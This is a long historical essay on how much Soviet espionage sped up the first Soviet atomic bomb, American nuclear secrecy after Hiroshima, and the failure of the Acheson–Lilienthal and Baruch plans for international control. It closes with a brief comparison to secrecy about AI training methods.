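Estimates range from about one year to about three. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, estimate about a year. Ord gives one to two years as the usual figure and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for two. Rhodes's main reason is that the Soviet Union learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than in August 1945, when the Americans published the idea. Holloway's account implies the largest saving, since he reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

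Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that espionage let the Soviet Union build the bomb with a fraction of the cost, time and manpower that the United States had needed, though he does not give a number. He reasons that the Americans tried several ways of doing most things, while the Soviet Union had to pursue only the ones that worked. This is surely right about some of the research, but it does not fit the project as a whole very well. The Soviet Union took four years from the decision to go all out, while the United States took slightly under three. The CIA estimated the Soviet workforce at more than three times the American peak, although an outside estimate of a secret programme may be far off. Haynes could make the smaller claim that a country devastated by war would have needed even longer without help, and he would probably be right.

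Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. He notes that Soviet scientists redid all of the work independently, so it is hard to say how much effort the documents spared them. He adds that most of the labour in building a nuclear weapon goes into making the fissile material, and that the Soviet Union had to work out most of that for itself, despite having some intelligence on the processes.

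Wellerstein's second objection can be put as a calculation. A bomb needs both a design and fissile material, so it is ready at the later of two dates. Suppose that without spying the design would be ready after D years and the material after M years, and that spying brings the design forward by d years and the material by m. Then

time saved = max(D, M) − max(D − d, M − m)

where max means the larger of the two numbers. Let the design take five years without spying and the material six. If spying brings the design forward by three years and the material by one, the design is ready after two years and the material after five. The bomb arrives after five years instead of six, which is one year sooner. The other two years saved on the design make no difference, because the designers finish early and then have to wait for material.

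The result changes if the design would have come last without the spies. The table shows this case and one in which spying helps only with the design. All the figures are invented.

| | Design, without and with spying | Material, without and with spying | Bomb, without and with spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material comes last either way | 5 → 2 years | 6 → 5 years | 6 → 5 years | 1 year |
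| Design would have come last without spying | 7 → 4 years | 6 → 5 years | 7 → 5 years | 2 years |
| Spying helps only with the design | 5 → 2 years | 6 → 6 years | 6 → 6 years | none |

The supply of plutonium clearly determined how soon the actual project could test a bomb. Stalin wanted a test at the beginning of 1948, but the production reactor did not reach its design power until that June, and the plants took another year to produce enough plutonium. The test followed about two months later. No bomb design could have met Stalin's deadline. Even at the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had only 19 kilograms of plutonium, by Chernyshev's figures, while the American reactors had made about 950.

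### Uranium

Soviet plutonium production was delayed largely by a shortage of uranium. Kurchatov had 20 kilograms in 1943, while even the experimental reactor F-1 later used nearly 50 tons. In July 1943 he asked for 100 tons by the end of 1945, but the government's plan for 1944 provided for half a ton of uranium metal. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Chernyshev concludes that the Soviet Union would hardly have produced a bomb much sooner if Stalin had expanded the project earlier, because the country did not have the uranium.

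Some of the uranium came from Germany. Soviet teams searched for it in the territory the Red Army had occupied, and according to Ord, Kurchatov said that what they found brought forward the first production reactor by about a year. Since a lack of plutonium was holding up the bomb, the find probably sped up the bomb by nearly as much. This German uranium alone may therefore have saved as much time as Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute to all Soviet intelligence.

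The shortage also weakens Rhodes's argument. The spies told Kurchatov about plutonium 29 months before the Americans made it public, but for most of that time he had about a hundred people and far too little uranium for a reactor. Chernyshev writes that intelligence mattered most between 1941 and 1945 and Soviet work mattered most after that, but the project was least able to use the intelligence in those earlier years.

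Kurchatov did make some use of the head start. From September 1944 his laboratory could make traces of plutonium with a cyclotron and study its chemistry, and by the summer of 1945 he had chosen the type of production reactor. Without the spies, he would have had to begin both jobs after Hiroshima. Starting early might have saved several months or a year, but it is hard to explain a saving of two years by the plutonium work alone.

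### Could the Soviet Union have designed a bomb by itself?

The case for a larger saving depends on implosion. Without Fuchs and Hall, Khariton's designers would have had to discover for themselves that a plutonium bomb needed implosion, because the Americans left it out of the account they published in August 1945. They would then have had to develop it from scratch. Ord rates implosion as exceptionally difficult and doubts that even Los Alamos could have managed it in time without three particular experts. If Soviet designers had still been working on it in 1950, the plutonium would have been ready before the design, as in the second row of the table, and espionage would have saved more than a year.

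Some evidence suggests that Soviet scientists would not have struggled for very long without espionage. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American one. Holloway believes its scientists also developed thermonuclear weapons independently. The 1951 test fits his estimate that the country could have built a bomb on its own by 1951 or 1952, but doesn't prove it. By then the designers had spent years studying a working American design, and they might have been slower without it.

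British physicists had worked alongside the Americans at Los Alamos, so Britain knew at least as much about the bomb as the Soviet Union did and had no reason to suspect the information was false. Fuchs himself returned to Britain to become a senior scientist in its programme, while continuing to report to Moscow. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The gap must be due mainly to how much each government was prepared to spend and how quickly it could build reactors and plants.

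One to two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate, and the lower end looks somewhat more likely if the Soviet designers were as good as the 1951 bomb suggests. Even one year could have mattered. Haynes says that when Stalin approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, he listed the Soviet bomb among his reasons for changing his mind. The invasion began that June, so if the Soviet test had come a year later, in August 1950, Stalin would have had to decide without it. He would still have had his two other reasons, the communist victory in China and an American speech that left South Korea out of the area the United States promised to defend.

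## What did the United States publish after Hiroshima, and what did its secrecy cost?

Truman told Stalin almost nothing about the bomb at Potsdam, but sixteen days later he approved the release of the Smyth Report, a book on how the Americans had made it. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the report. The War Department gave it to the newspapers for publication on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The book spent three months on the New York Times best-seller list, and its publisher eventually sold almost 127,000 copies.

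### Why Groves wanted a book

Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), recalled that an official account appealed both to people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and to those who wanted to tell it as little as possible. Supporters of openness thought citizens could not judge atomic policy without the facts. Groves and his security officers thought too many people had worked on the project for all of them to keep quiet, and that an official account would limit what they could say. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, adds that Groves also needed to show how he had spent so much money.

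Smyth worked to written rules. He could include a fact only if it helped readers understand the project or was of real use to American scientists. It also had to be harmless in at least one of these ways:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 people, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

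Under the laboratory test, no single published fact could save a rival more than 15 person-years of work, when the whole project had taken about 220,000. But the rules applied to each fact separately and didn't limit how much work a rival could save by using all of them together.

Smyth could therefore describe the basic physics, the organisation of the project, and roughly how the successful methods of making fissile material worked. He left out implosion, most of the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, and the design of the porous barriers at Oak Ridge. The only bomb design he mentioned was the "obvious method" of firing one piece of material into another.

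Some critics argued that the general account Groves released in the Smyth Report was more valuable than the details he withheld, because a country that knew which methods worked would find the details itself. For this reason, the French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt later called the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, though he still thought the Americans were right to publish it. Soviet spies had already told Kurchatov much of what was in it, but he could not show their reports to most of his colleagues. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in Russian, and it was probably more useful to the engineers under Kurchatov than to him.

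### A sentence about Hanford

Some of the fragments left over from fission absorb neutrons, and as they build up in a reactor they can stop the chain reaction, which engineers call poisoning. At Hanford, one of these fragments, a form of xenon, absorbed so many neutrons that it nearly prevented the plutonium reactors from running. Anyone designing a first large reactor would want to know this in advance and allow for it.

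The army's first edition of the Smyth Report, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen poisoning effect that had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Groves considered the subject a borderline secret. Someone then reconsidered, and the edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence.

The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version contains the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the text in great detail. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog uses the case to illustrate a common problem with secrecy, that people look harder at something once they notice an attempt to hide it.

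The translation proves that Soviet readers compared editions, but not that the deletion helped them build a reactor. They could have read the sentence in the army's edition, and one of the blog's readers also found it in the British edition of 1945. In 1962 Smyth listed the xenon effect among the major secrets he had kept. This was true in a narrow sense, because the deleted sentence did not mention xenon or how strongly it absorbs neutrons. But the translators could learn from the deletion that the Americans considered this problem worth hiding.

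### Nine physicists in Philadelphia

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to see how much of the missing material they could work out for themselves. They had spent the war on radar, were not experts on the bomb, and had never promised to keep it secret. They took turns giving seminars based on the Smyth Report and the prewar literature, and early in 1946 they sent the results to a publisher as a book.

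One chapter explained how to calculate a critical mass and described two ways of setting off a bomb. One was the gun, and the other was to compress the core by "a spherically symmetrical implosion", the method used in the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. The government treated even the word "implosion" as secret and did not release the idea until 1951.

The authors agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, pointed out that asking for a particular passage to be removed would confirm that it was correct. He urged the department to say only that the book did not describe project work. Groves wanted the section on bomb design removed. William Hutchinson, the head of the declassification office, accused the group of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, the group's leader, answered that their figure for plutonium production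 came from Bohr, as quoted in the New York Times, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

The group gave in and cut the section. By the time the book appeared in late 1948, it was out of date, and hardly anyone noticed it. The original manuscript and seminar notes were already circulating in 30 or 40 copies, and the publisher had lost the list of who had them.

The episode is good but imperfect evidence that outsiders could reach the main ideas quickly once they knew a bomb was possible. William Parsons, a naval officer who had led ordnance work at Los Alamos, suspected that the group had tried out guesses on physicists from the laboratory and watched their reactions. Even if Soviet designers had reached the idea without help from spies, they could still have spent a long time making it work.

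### Secret from the moment it exists

While the Pennsylvania group was dealing with Groves, Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act. Truman signed it in August 1946, and the following January a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada led Congress to toughen the penalties for disclosure, which included death, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

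The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except for anything the government has explicitly released. Government information is usually classified only when an official decides it should be. *A Culture of Secrecy* describes Restricted Data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret unless officials act to release it. They sometimes release one fact at a time. For example, FAS's *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online* reports that in December 2011 the government declassified the fact that it had held 95.4 metric tons of plutonium on 30 September 2009.

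Congress did not say whether "all data" included data that private citizens had produced. Many people at the time thought it did. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design from library books could commit a crime by publishing it.

For thirty years few people tested this. Then in 1979 the activist Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Most of his information came from encyclopaedias and other public sources. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers, declared the article Restricted Data and won a temporary injunction against it. To win it, the department had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, the same problem Bradbury had noticed in 1946.

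On appeal, the judges seemed to doubt that anyone could make readily available information secret, but the government dropped the case before they ruled. According to Wellerstein, no court ever decided whether the idea of Restricted Data was valid, though one contributor to the roundtable writes that a court invalidated it. Without a ruling against it, the rule survives, but the government has reason to avoid another test. In 1979 the government's own lawyers could not tell which facts were already public, and one of them said that "nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there."

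### Was there a secret to keep?

Many of the project's scientists thought secrecy was misguided. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover for themselves whatever American physicists had learned. They argued that secrecy might slow another country slightly but would do more damage to American science, which depended on open discussion. Smyth, too, thought that Hiroshima had been "the great disclosure" and that other industrial countries now needed only time.

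Groves and the better-informed generals accepted that scientists anywhere could learn the physics from nature. They worried about revealing the inventive tricks and industrial know-how that a rival would otherwise have to work out slowly and at great expense.

In a reply to a reader of his blog, Wellerstein pointed out that the scientists and the generals understood the purpose of secrecy differently. The scientists assumed it was meant to preserve the American monopoly forever, which they rightly thought impossible. The generals wanted to make a bomb more expensive to build, perhaps enough to discourage some countries from trying, and to delay those that went ahead. Wellerstein thought both arguments had some merit.

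Secrecy had failed by the scientists' standard when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, though it may have achieved some of what the generals hoped for. If the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, better security might have extended the monopoly by about that much. In 1962, knowing that there had been no atomic war in the meantime, Smyth thought a delay of that length no longer seemed very important.

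Smyth also noted that the United States released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union still built one very quickly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fuchs had passed on some early American work on the bomb, though Holloway believes the Soviet design was independent.

Groves took the argument about know-how too far. In a 1948 magazine article quoted by War on the Rocks, he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if the Americans had sent it their complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The Soviet Union had only part of that information and built a bomb in about four years. His claim also weakened the case for his own policy, because there was much less reason to keep the blueprints secret if a rival who had them all would still need a decade.

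### The long forecasts

Groves had some basis for his confidence. In 1945 he heard testimony from the industrialists whose companies had built the plants. One of them, Rafferty, said the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a diffusion plant without American knowledge, and five just to develop the barrier. But forecasting also required judging Soviet industry, and Groves was no expert on that. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that he gave three different ranges within three months in 1945 and hedged each one. In September he gave the War Department an estimate of ten years, including three for the science.

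The table gives some forecasts made before the Soviet test. Several come from Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises a book by the historian Michael Gordin.

| Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Groves, June 1948 | 1955 at the earliest |
| An engineer writing in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 |
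| Joint Chiefs of Staff | mid- to late 1950s |
| Many scientists | 1952 |
| CIA, 1949 | mid-1953 |
| Air Force | about right |

Scientists mostly gave shorter estimates than Groves of how long the monopoly would last, but secrecy made it hard for them to challenge him. Bush and Conant's figure of three or four years never reached Roosevelt, and the Franck Report was secret. After the war, scientists could say in public that the monopoly would be brief, but they could not support this with classified details about ore, plants or production. When someone told Groves that almost all the project's scientists disagreed with him, he replied that they did not understand the problem, which he considered one of engineering.

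His critics needed to know about uranium, among other things. According to Marginal Revolution, many commentators did not realise that the Soviet Union had 40 per cent of the world's known reserves. Much of this must have been poor ore, since the United States and Britain controlled most of the high-grade supply, but a government willing to spend enough could use it.

The Soviet Union also hid its project well, and even the CIA, with its access to secret information, was wrong. A CIA account of the failure quotes an early intelligence estimate in which analysts admitted that a forecast ten years ahead could not rest on evidence. They projected from what they knew of Soviet science and industry and from American experience. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

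### How many bombs were there?

The secrecy system was better at controlling Americans than at stopping spies. Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos without catching any of the spies there. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at preventing leaks to newspapers, allied governments and Congress.

After the war, the size of the American nuclear stockpile became one of the most closely guarded secrets, largely because it was so small. When David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported to Truman in 1947, he left the number of assembled bombs out of the written report and recited it from memory.

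Military planners apparently did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A 1946 war plan assumed 196, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. The planners may have meant 196 as the number they would need rather than the number they expected to have. Even so, they could not plan realistically without knowing that they were short by a factor of 28. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under an international agreement, and few of the Americans who argued about the offer knew how few bombs that was.

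## How was the Acheson–Lilienthal plan meant to work, and why did it fail?

The American offer of June 1946 was based on a report that five consultants wrote in under eight weeks the previous winter. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January. Byrnes, the secretary of state, needed a policy for the American delegate. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, whose other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee gave most of the work to the consultants, a board led by David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity producer.

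Oppenheimer was the only physicist on the board, and the others were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he taught his colleagues about atomic energy and then did most of the drafting. Like Bohr, the board thought the American monopoly could not last. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on 16 March.

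### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants began with the most popular proposal and unanimously concluded that it would not work. Under it, countries would promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the product.

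The inspectors would also need to be numerous and intrusive. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that good scientists probably wouldn't work as inspectors, and that the job would attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Such recruits would be ill-equipped, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory whose operating principle he has never heard of. Its main objection was that national rivalry would wreck an inspection system, because mutual suspicion would push even honest governments into secret programmes, as Bohr had feared.

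### What the Authority would run

The consultants therefore proposed transferring the dangerous work from governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries and all plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because the consultants thought it had to know more about them than anyone who might try to evade its controls.

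The Acheson–Lilienthal report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. Governments, universities and companies would have been allowed to do everything else, with licences where necessary, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, building small research reactors and eventually operating some power stations.

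This division would have made inspection much easier. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, finding anyone else's mine would prove a violation, whereas if governments could mine for peaceful purposes, inspectors would also have to find out where the ore went. The Authority's engineers and geologists could do much of the inspecting during their ordinary work. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

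The plan depended on the need for uranium, the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into a nuclear explosive, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, so the Authority could gradually narrow its search. Poor ore was a weak point, since a determined government might use deposits that no company would mine. The consultants wanted the Authority to keep studying how to extract uranium from such deposits.

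### Denatured fuel and a year of warning

Power stations were harder to classify, because they needed a lot of fissile material and the consultants wanted countries to be able to run some themselves. They proposed denaturing the fuel by mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, which made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. A government that diverted the fuel would need an isotope separation plant before it could make a weapon. The fuel would come from the Authority's own reactors, which would generate about as much power as the licensed ones, so about half of all nuclear power would remain an international monopoly.

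The public thought denaturing was a more complete safeguard than it was, so Groves called together twelve of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct the impression. Their press release of 9 April, included in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), explained that denaturing would sometimes only weaken a bomb and could not make a control system safe by itself. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. Without it, the licensed power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run nearly all nuclear power. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, but probably not that far.

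The Authority could not defend its plants against the host country, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. Their report includes an estimate of how long a country would need after a seizure to produce a useful number of bombs (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, gave a similar figure in his 1946 speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The table compares these figures with estimates for other ways of breaking the agreement.

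| What a government might do | Time before it had bombs | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the Authority's plants | A year or more for enough to affect a war | Consultants |
| Seize the Authority's plants | 12 months for one bomb, perhaps much less after secret preparation | Baruch |
| Divert the fuel of one licensed power reactor | Two or three years for a small number | Consultants |
| Build a plant to undo denaturing and process the fuel | One to three years for a significant number | The twelve scientists |
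| Use such a plant if it already existed | Some months | The twelve scientists |
| Start from nothing | Several years | Baruch |

A year's warning is useful only if other countries act on it. The consultants expected them to take over the plants in their own territory and prepare for atomic war. The plan would therefore have made a surprise attack much harder, but a country determined to break it could still have started an arms race.

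### What the United States would disclose, and when

The Authority could not run plants without know-how, so the plan would eventually have required the United States to give up all its atomic secrets. The consultants accepted this because they thought international control was impossible in the long run unless every country had the same knowledge. But they did not want to release it all at once, and Acheson's committee described four stages in its covering letter.

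| Stage | What the United States would release | What it would still keep |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations discusses the plan | Enough theory and description for delegates to judge whether the plan could work | Other scientific secrets, know-how and bomb design |
| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Know-how and bomb design |
| The Authority is ready to start industrial production | The technology and know-how for that work | Bomb design |
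| The Authority is ready to take on research into explosives | How to build a bomb | Nothing |

The consultants used a secret report from December 1945 to work out what the first stage required. In it, seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and the other wartime heads of the project's major laboratories, had sorted its secrets into three classes. They recommended releasing the first class immediately and the second eventually, since secrecy about basic science would hurt American research. They wanted to keep the third class secret unless there was effective international control. The consultants found that delegates would need nothing from the third class and only about a third of the items in the second. The United States could therefore begin by disclosing facts that its scientists already wanted to publish.

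Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb in five years, but would help a slower programme very little. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could manage a five-year programme. The consultants explained that theory would help a rival drop unworkable methods, settle designs sooner and work on several steps at once. The Soviet Union would probably have gained less than a year, because its spies had already given Kurchatov much of this help, though the committee did not know that.

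Releasing too little information was also risky. Delegates could hardly agree to a plan unless they understood the subject well enough to see that the Americans were not hiding anything important. The consultants warned that if the United States later gave the Authority information too cautiously, the Authority might never begin to function.

The consultants could be fairly generous with information because the United States would keep its bombs, plants and stockpiles throughout the early stages. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would still be ahead. The consultants wrote that this advantage would depend on "material things" and less and less on other people's ignorance. They thought a country could share more of its knowledge as an international body gained control of the materials. People who propose controlling compute now apply the same reasoning to AI. The reasoning worked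 for the bomb because a government that had learned everything in the first two stages would still have needed uranium, plants and several years to build one.

The consultants were much vaguer about when the United States would give up its physical nuclear assets. Acheson's committee wrote that the country would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the date to a later decision in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the report did not settle whether to destroy the existing bombs or hand them to the United Nations, and they think the omission was probably deliberate.

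### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him the power to shape policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. The proposal he presented to the UN Commission on 14 June kept the Authority, the licences and the spreading of plants among countries, but put much more emphasis on punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or interfering with the Authority. He also wanted to prevent the five great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect violators.

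Baruch also loosened the Authority's control over industry. It would own or manage whatever was potentially dangerous, but he left the arrangements for mines and refineries undecided. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as a shift towards private companies. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after an adequate control system, including punishments for violations, was working effectively.

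Zaidi and Dafoe also list an early survey of Soviet resources among the central features of Baruch's plan. They call it a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process after giving up very little. The idea of a survey predated Baruch's plan, since the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and wanted its geologists to be able to return to any region as knowledge improved.

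Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). He wanted to ban atomic weapons immediately and set up controls afterwards. According to the Australian delegation's cable about the meeting, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, he argued that distrust would grow as long as anyone went on producing such weapons. He also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise exchanges of scientific information and one to see that countries kept the agreement.

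| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | Authority owns and runs it | Authority owns or manages it | Stays with governments, which may not make weapons |
| Early steps | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons |
| End of American bombs | Late, with no date | Once controls and punishments work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
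| Violations | A signal for other countries to act | International penalties, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

Gromyko's plan was close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected, and it required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Historians believe the Soviet government proposed it mainly for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept it.

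Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered least. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all criticised Baruch's insistence that no country be able to veto sanctions. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other countries from fighting. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, so he could not easily compromise.

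On 30 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but an American government chronology held by ICAAD attributes it to the Commission, as does the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), which dates it a day later. The total of twelve countries also points to the Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's eleven members plus Canada.

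The two sides still disagreed about whether a ban should come first. The Wilson Center (1946) reproduces a telegram of 19 December in which Gromyko relayed a proposal that treated a ban as essential but unable to protect anyone by itself. Contemporary news reports collected in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* show him renewing his demand for an early ban, while the Commission's report made it part of a wider treaty. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats the plan as dead by early 1947.

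### Was the failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even without some of the things that went wrong, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. The best evidence is Stalin's determination to have a bomb. In June 1946, the month of Baruch's and Gromyko's speeches, he signed the resolution that set deadlines for two types of Soviet bomb. He also firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

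The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, examines papers from Stalin's files. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which introduces the same collection, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as following the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This fits Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion. But most of the papers date from the last three months of 1946, after Baruch had presented his terms in June and Truman had lost interest, so they can't show how Stalin would have answered a more generous offer in the spring.

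American reluctance to give up the bomb is harder to treat as a separate cause, because it harmed the plan mainly by shaping the terms Baruch offered. With its armies going home, the United States saw the bomb as its main defence against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable ban or "exclusive supremacy". Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as reluctant to part with the stockpile, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. Yet if Stalin had accepted Baruch's terms, Truman would have found it awkward to reject his own government's plan, though it would still have needed ratification. American reluctance may also have strengthened Stalin's resolve, since Gromyko recalled that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons.

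The order of the stages was itself a serious obstacle. In July 1946 Wallace wrote to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

Their complaint can be put as a simple condition. Suppose the Soviet Union gains G if the United States carries the plan through to the end, and loses L if the United States stops after the survey. If q is the chance that the Americans carry it through, joining is worthwhile only when

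q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L ÷ (G + L)

If the loss would be three times as large as the gain, q must be above 0.75. Stalin probably didn't trust Truman that much, and he had reason to think the loss would be large. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew little about Soviet sites, and a survey would have revealed where some of the mines were. A less thorough survey would have been safer for the Soviet Union but less reassuring to the Americans.

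The spy scare of February 1946 probably mattered less. Newspapers reported that Soviet agents in Canada and the United States had sought atomic secrets, and support for international control fell sharply. Groves may have leaked the story, though the FBI is another possible source. Some scientists became more cautious after hearing rumours that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Sharing the bomb was already unpopular. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed giving the secret to other countries, even though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

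Despite the scare, the consultants wrote most of their report in the weeks after the story broke, and the State Department published it in March. The scare may have done more harm by encouraging Truman to choose a delegate whom conservatives trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy towards the Soviet Union. Its effect is hard to separate from that of other events in the same weeks, including the Soviet failure to meet a deadline in Iran.

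The original report might also have failed, though some people think it had a better chance than Baruch's version. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the covering letter, Acheson (1946), *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, presents the unamended report as an opportunity to avoid the arms race. The talks would have been less hostile without Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto, but the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory to foreign geologists while the United States went on making bombs. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice, and he could have objected to the consultants' Authority on the same grounds.

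Soviet diplomats did object to the original Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to United Nations records of a General Assembly debate, the Soviet representative was still quoting Acheson's covering letter against the American position after more than three years of argument about control. The quoted passage was probably the one that left Washington to decide when to stop making bombs. Another delegate replied that the letter had introduced a technical report, not a plan.

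A fairer offer might have paired the survey with a halt to American bomb-making, which would have answered much of Wallace's and *Pravda*'s criticism. The American stockpile was still so small that the United States would have given up most of the lead it expected to build over the next few years. Stalin might well have refused even then, since he would still have had to let the geologists in and stop work on his own bomb.

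## How secret are AI training methods, and how do they spread?

No law makes AI training methods secret in the way the Atomic Energy Act made bomb designs secret. Companies decide what to publish, and the leading American ones now disclose very little about how they make their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still publish reports on new models, some very long, but these mostly cover safety and performance in tests.

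### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marked the turn to secrecy. Three years earlier, the company had published GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens, or word fragments) and the mix of sources. For GPT-4, it withheld the size, architecture, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

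Outsiders could work out a good deal from the GPT-3 figures. A common rule of thumb for the compute used to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published.

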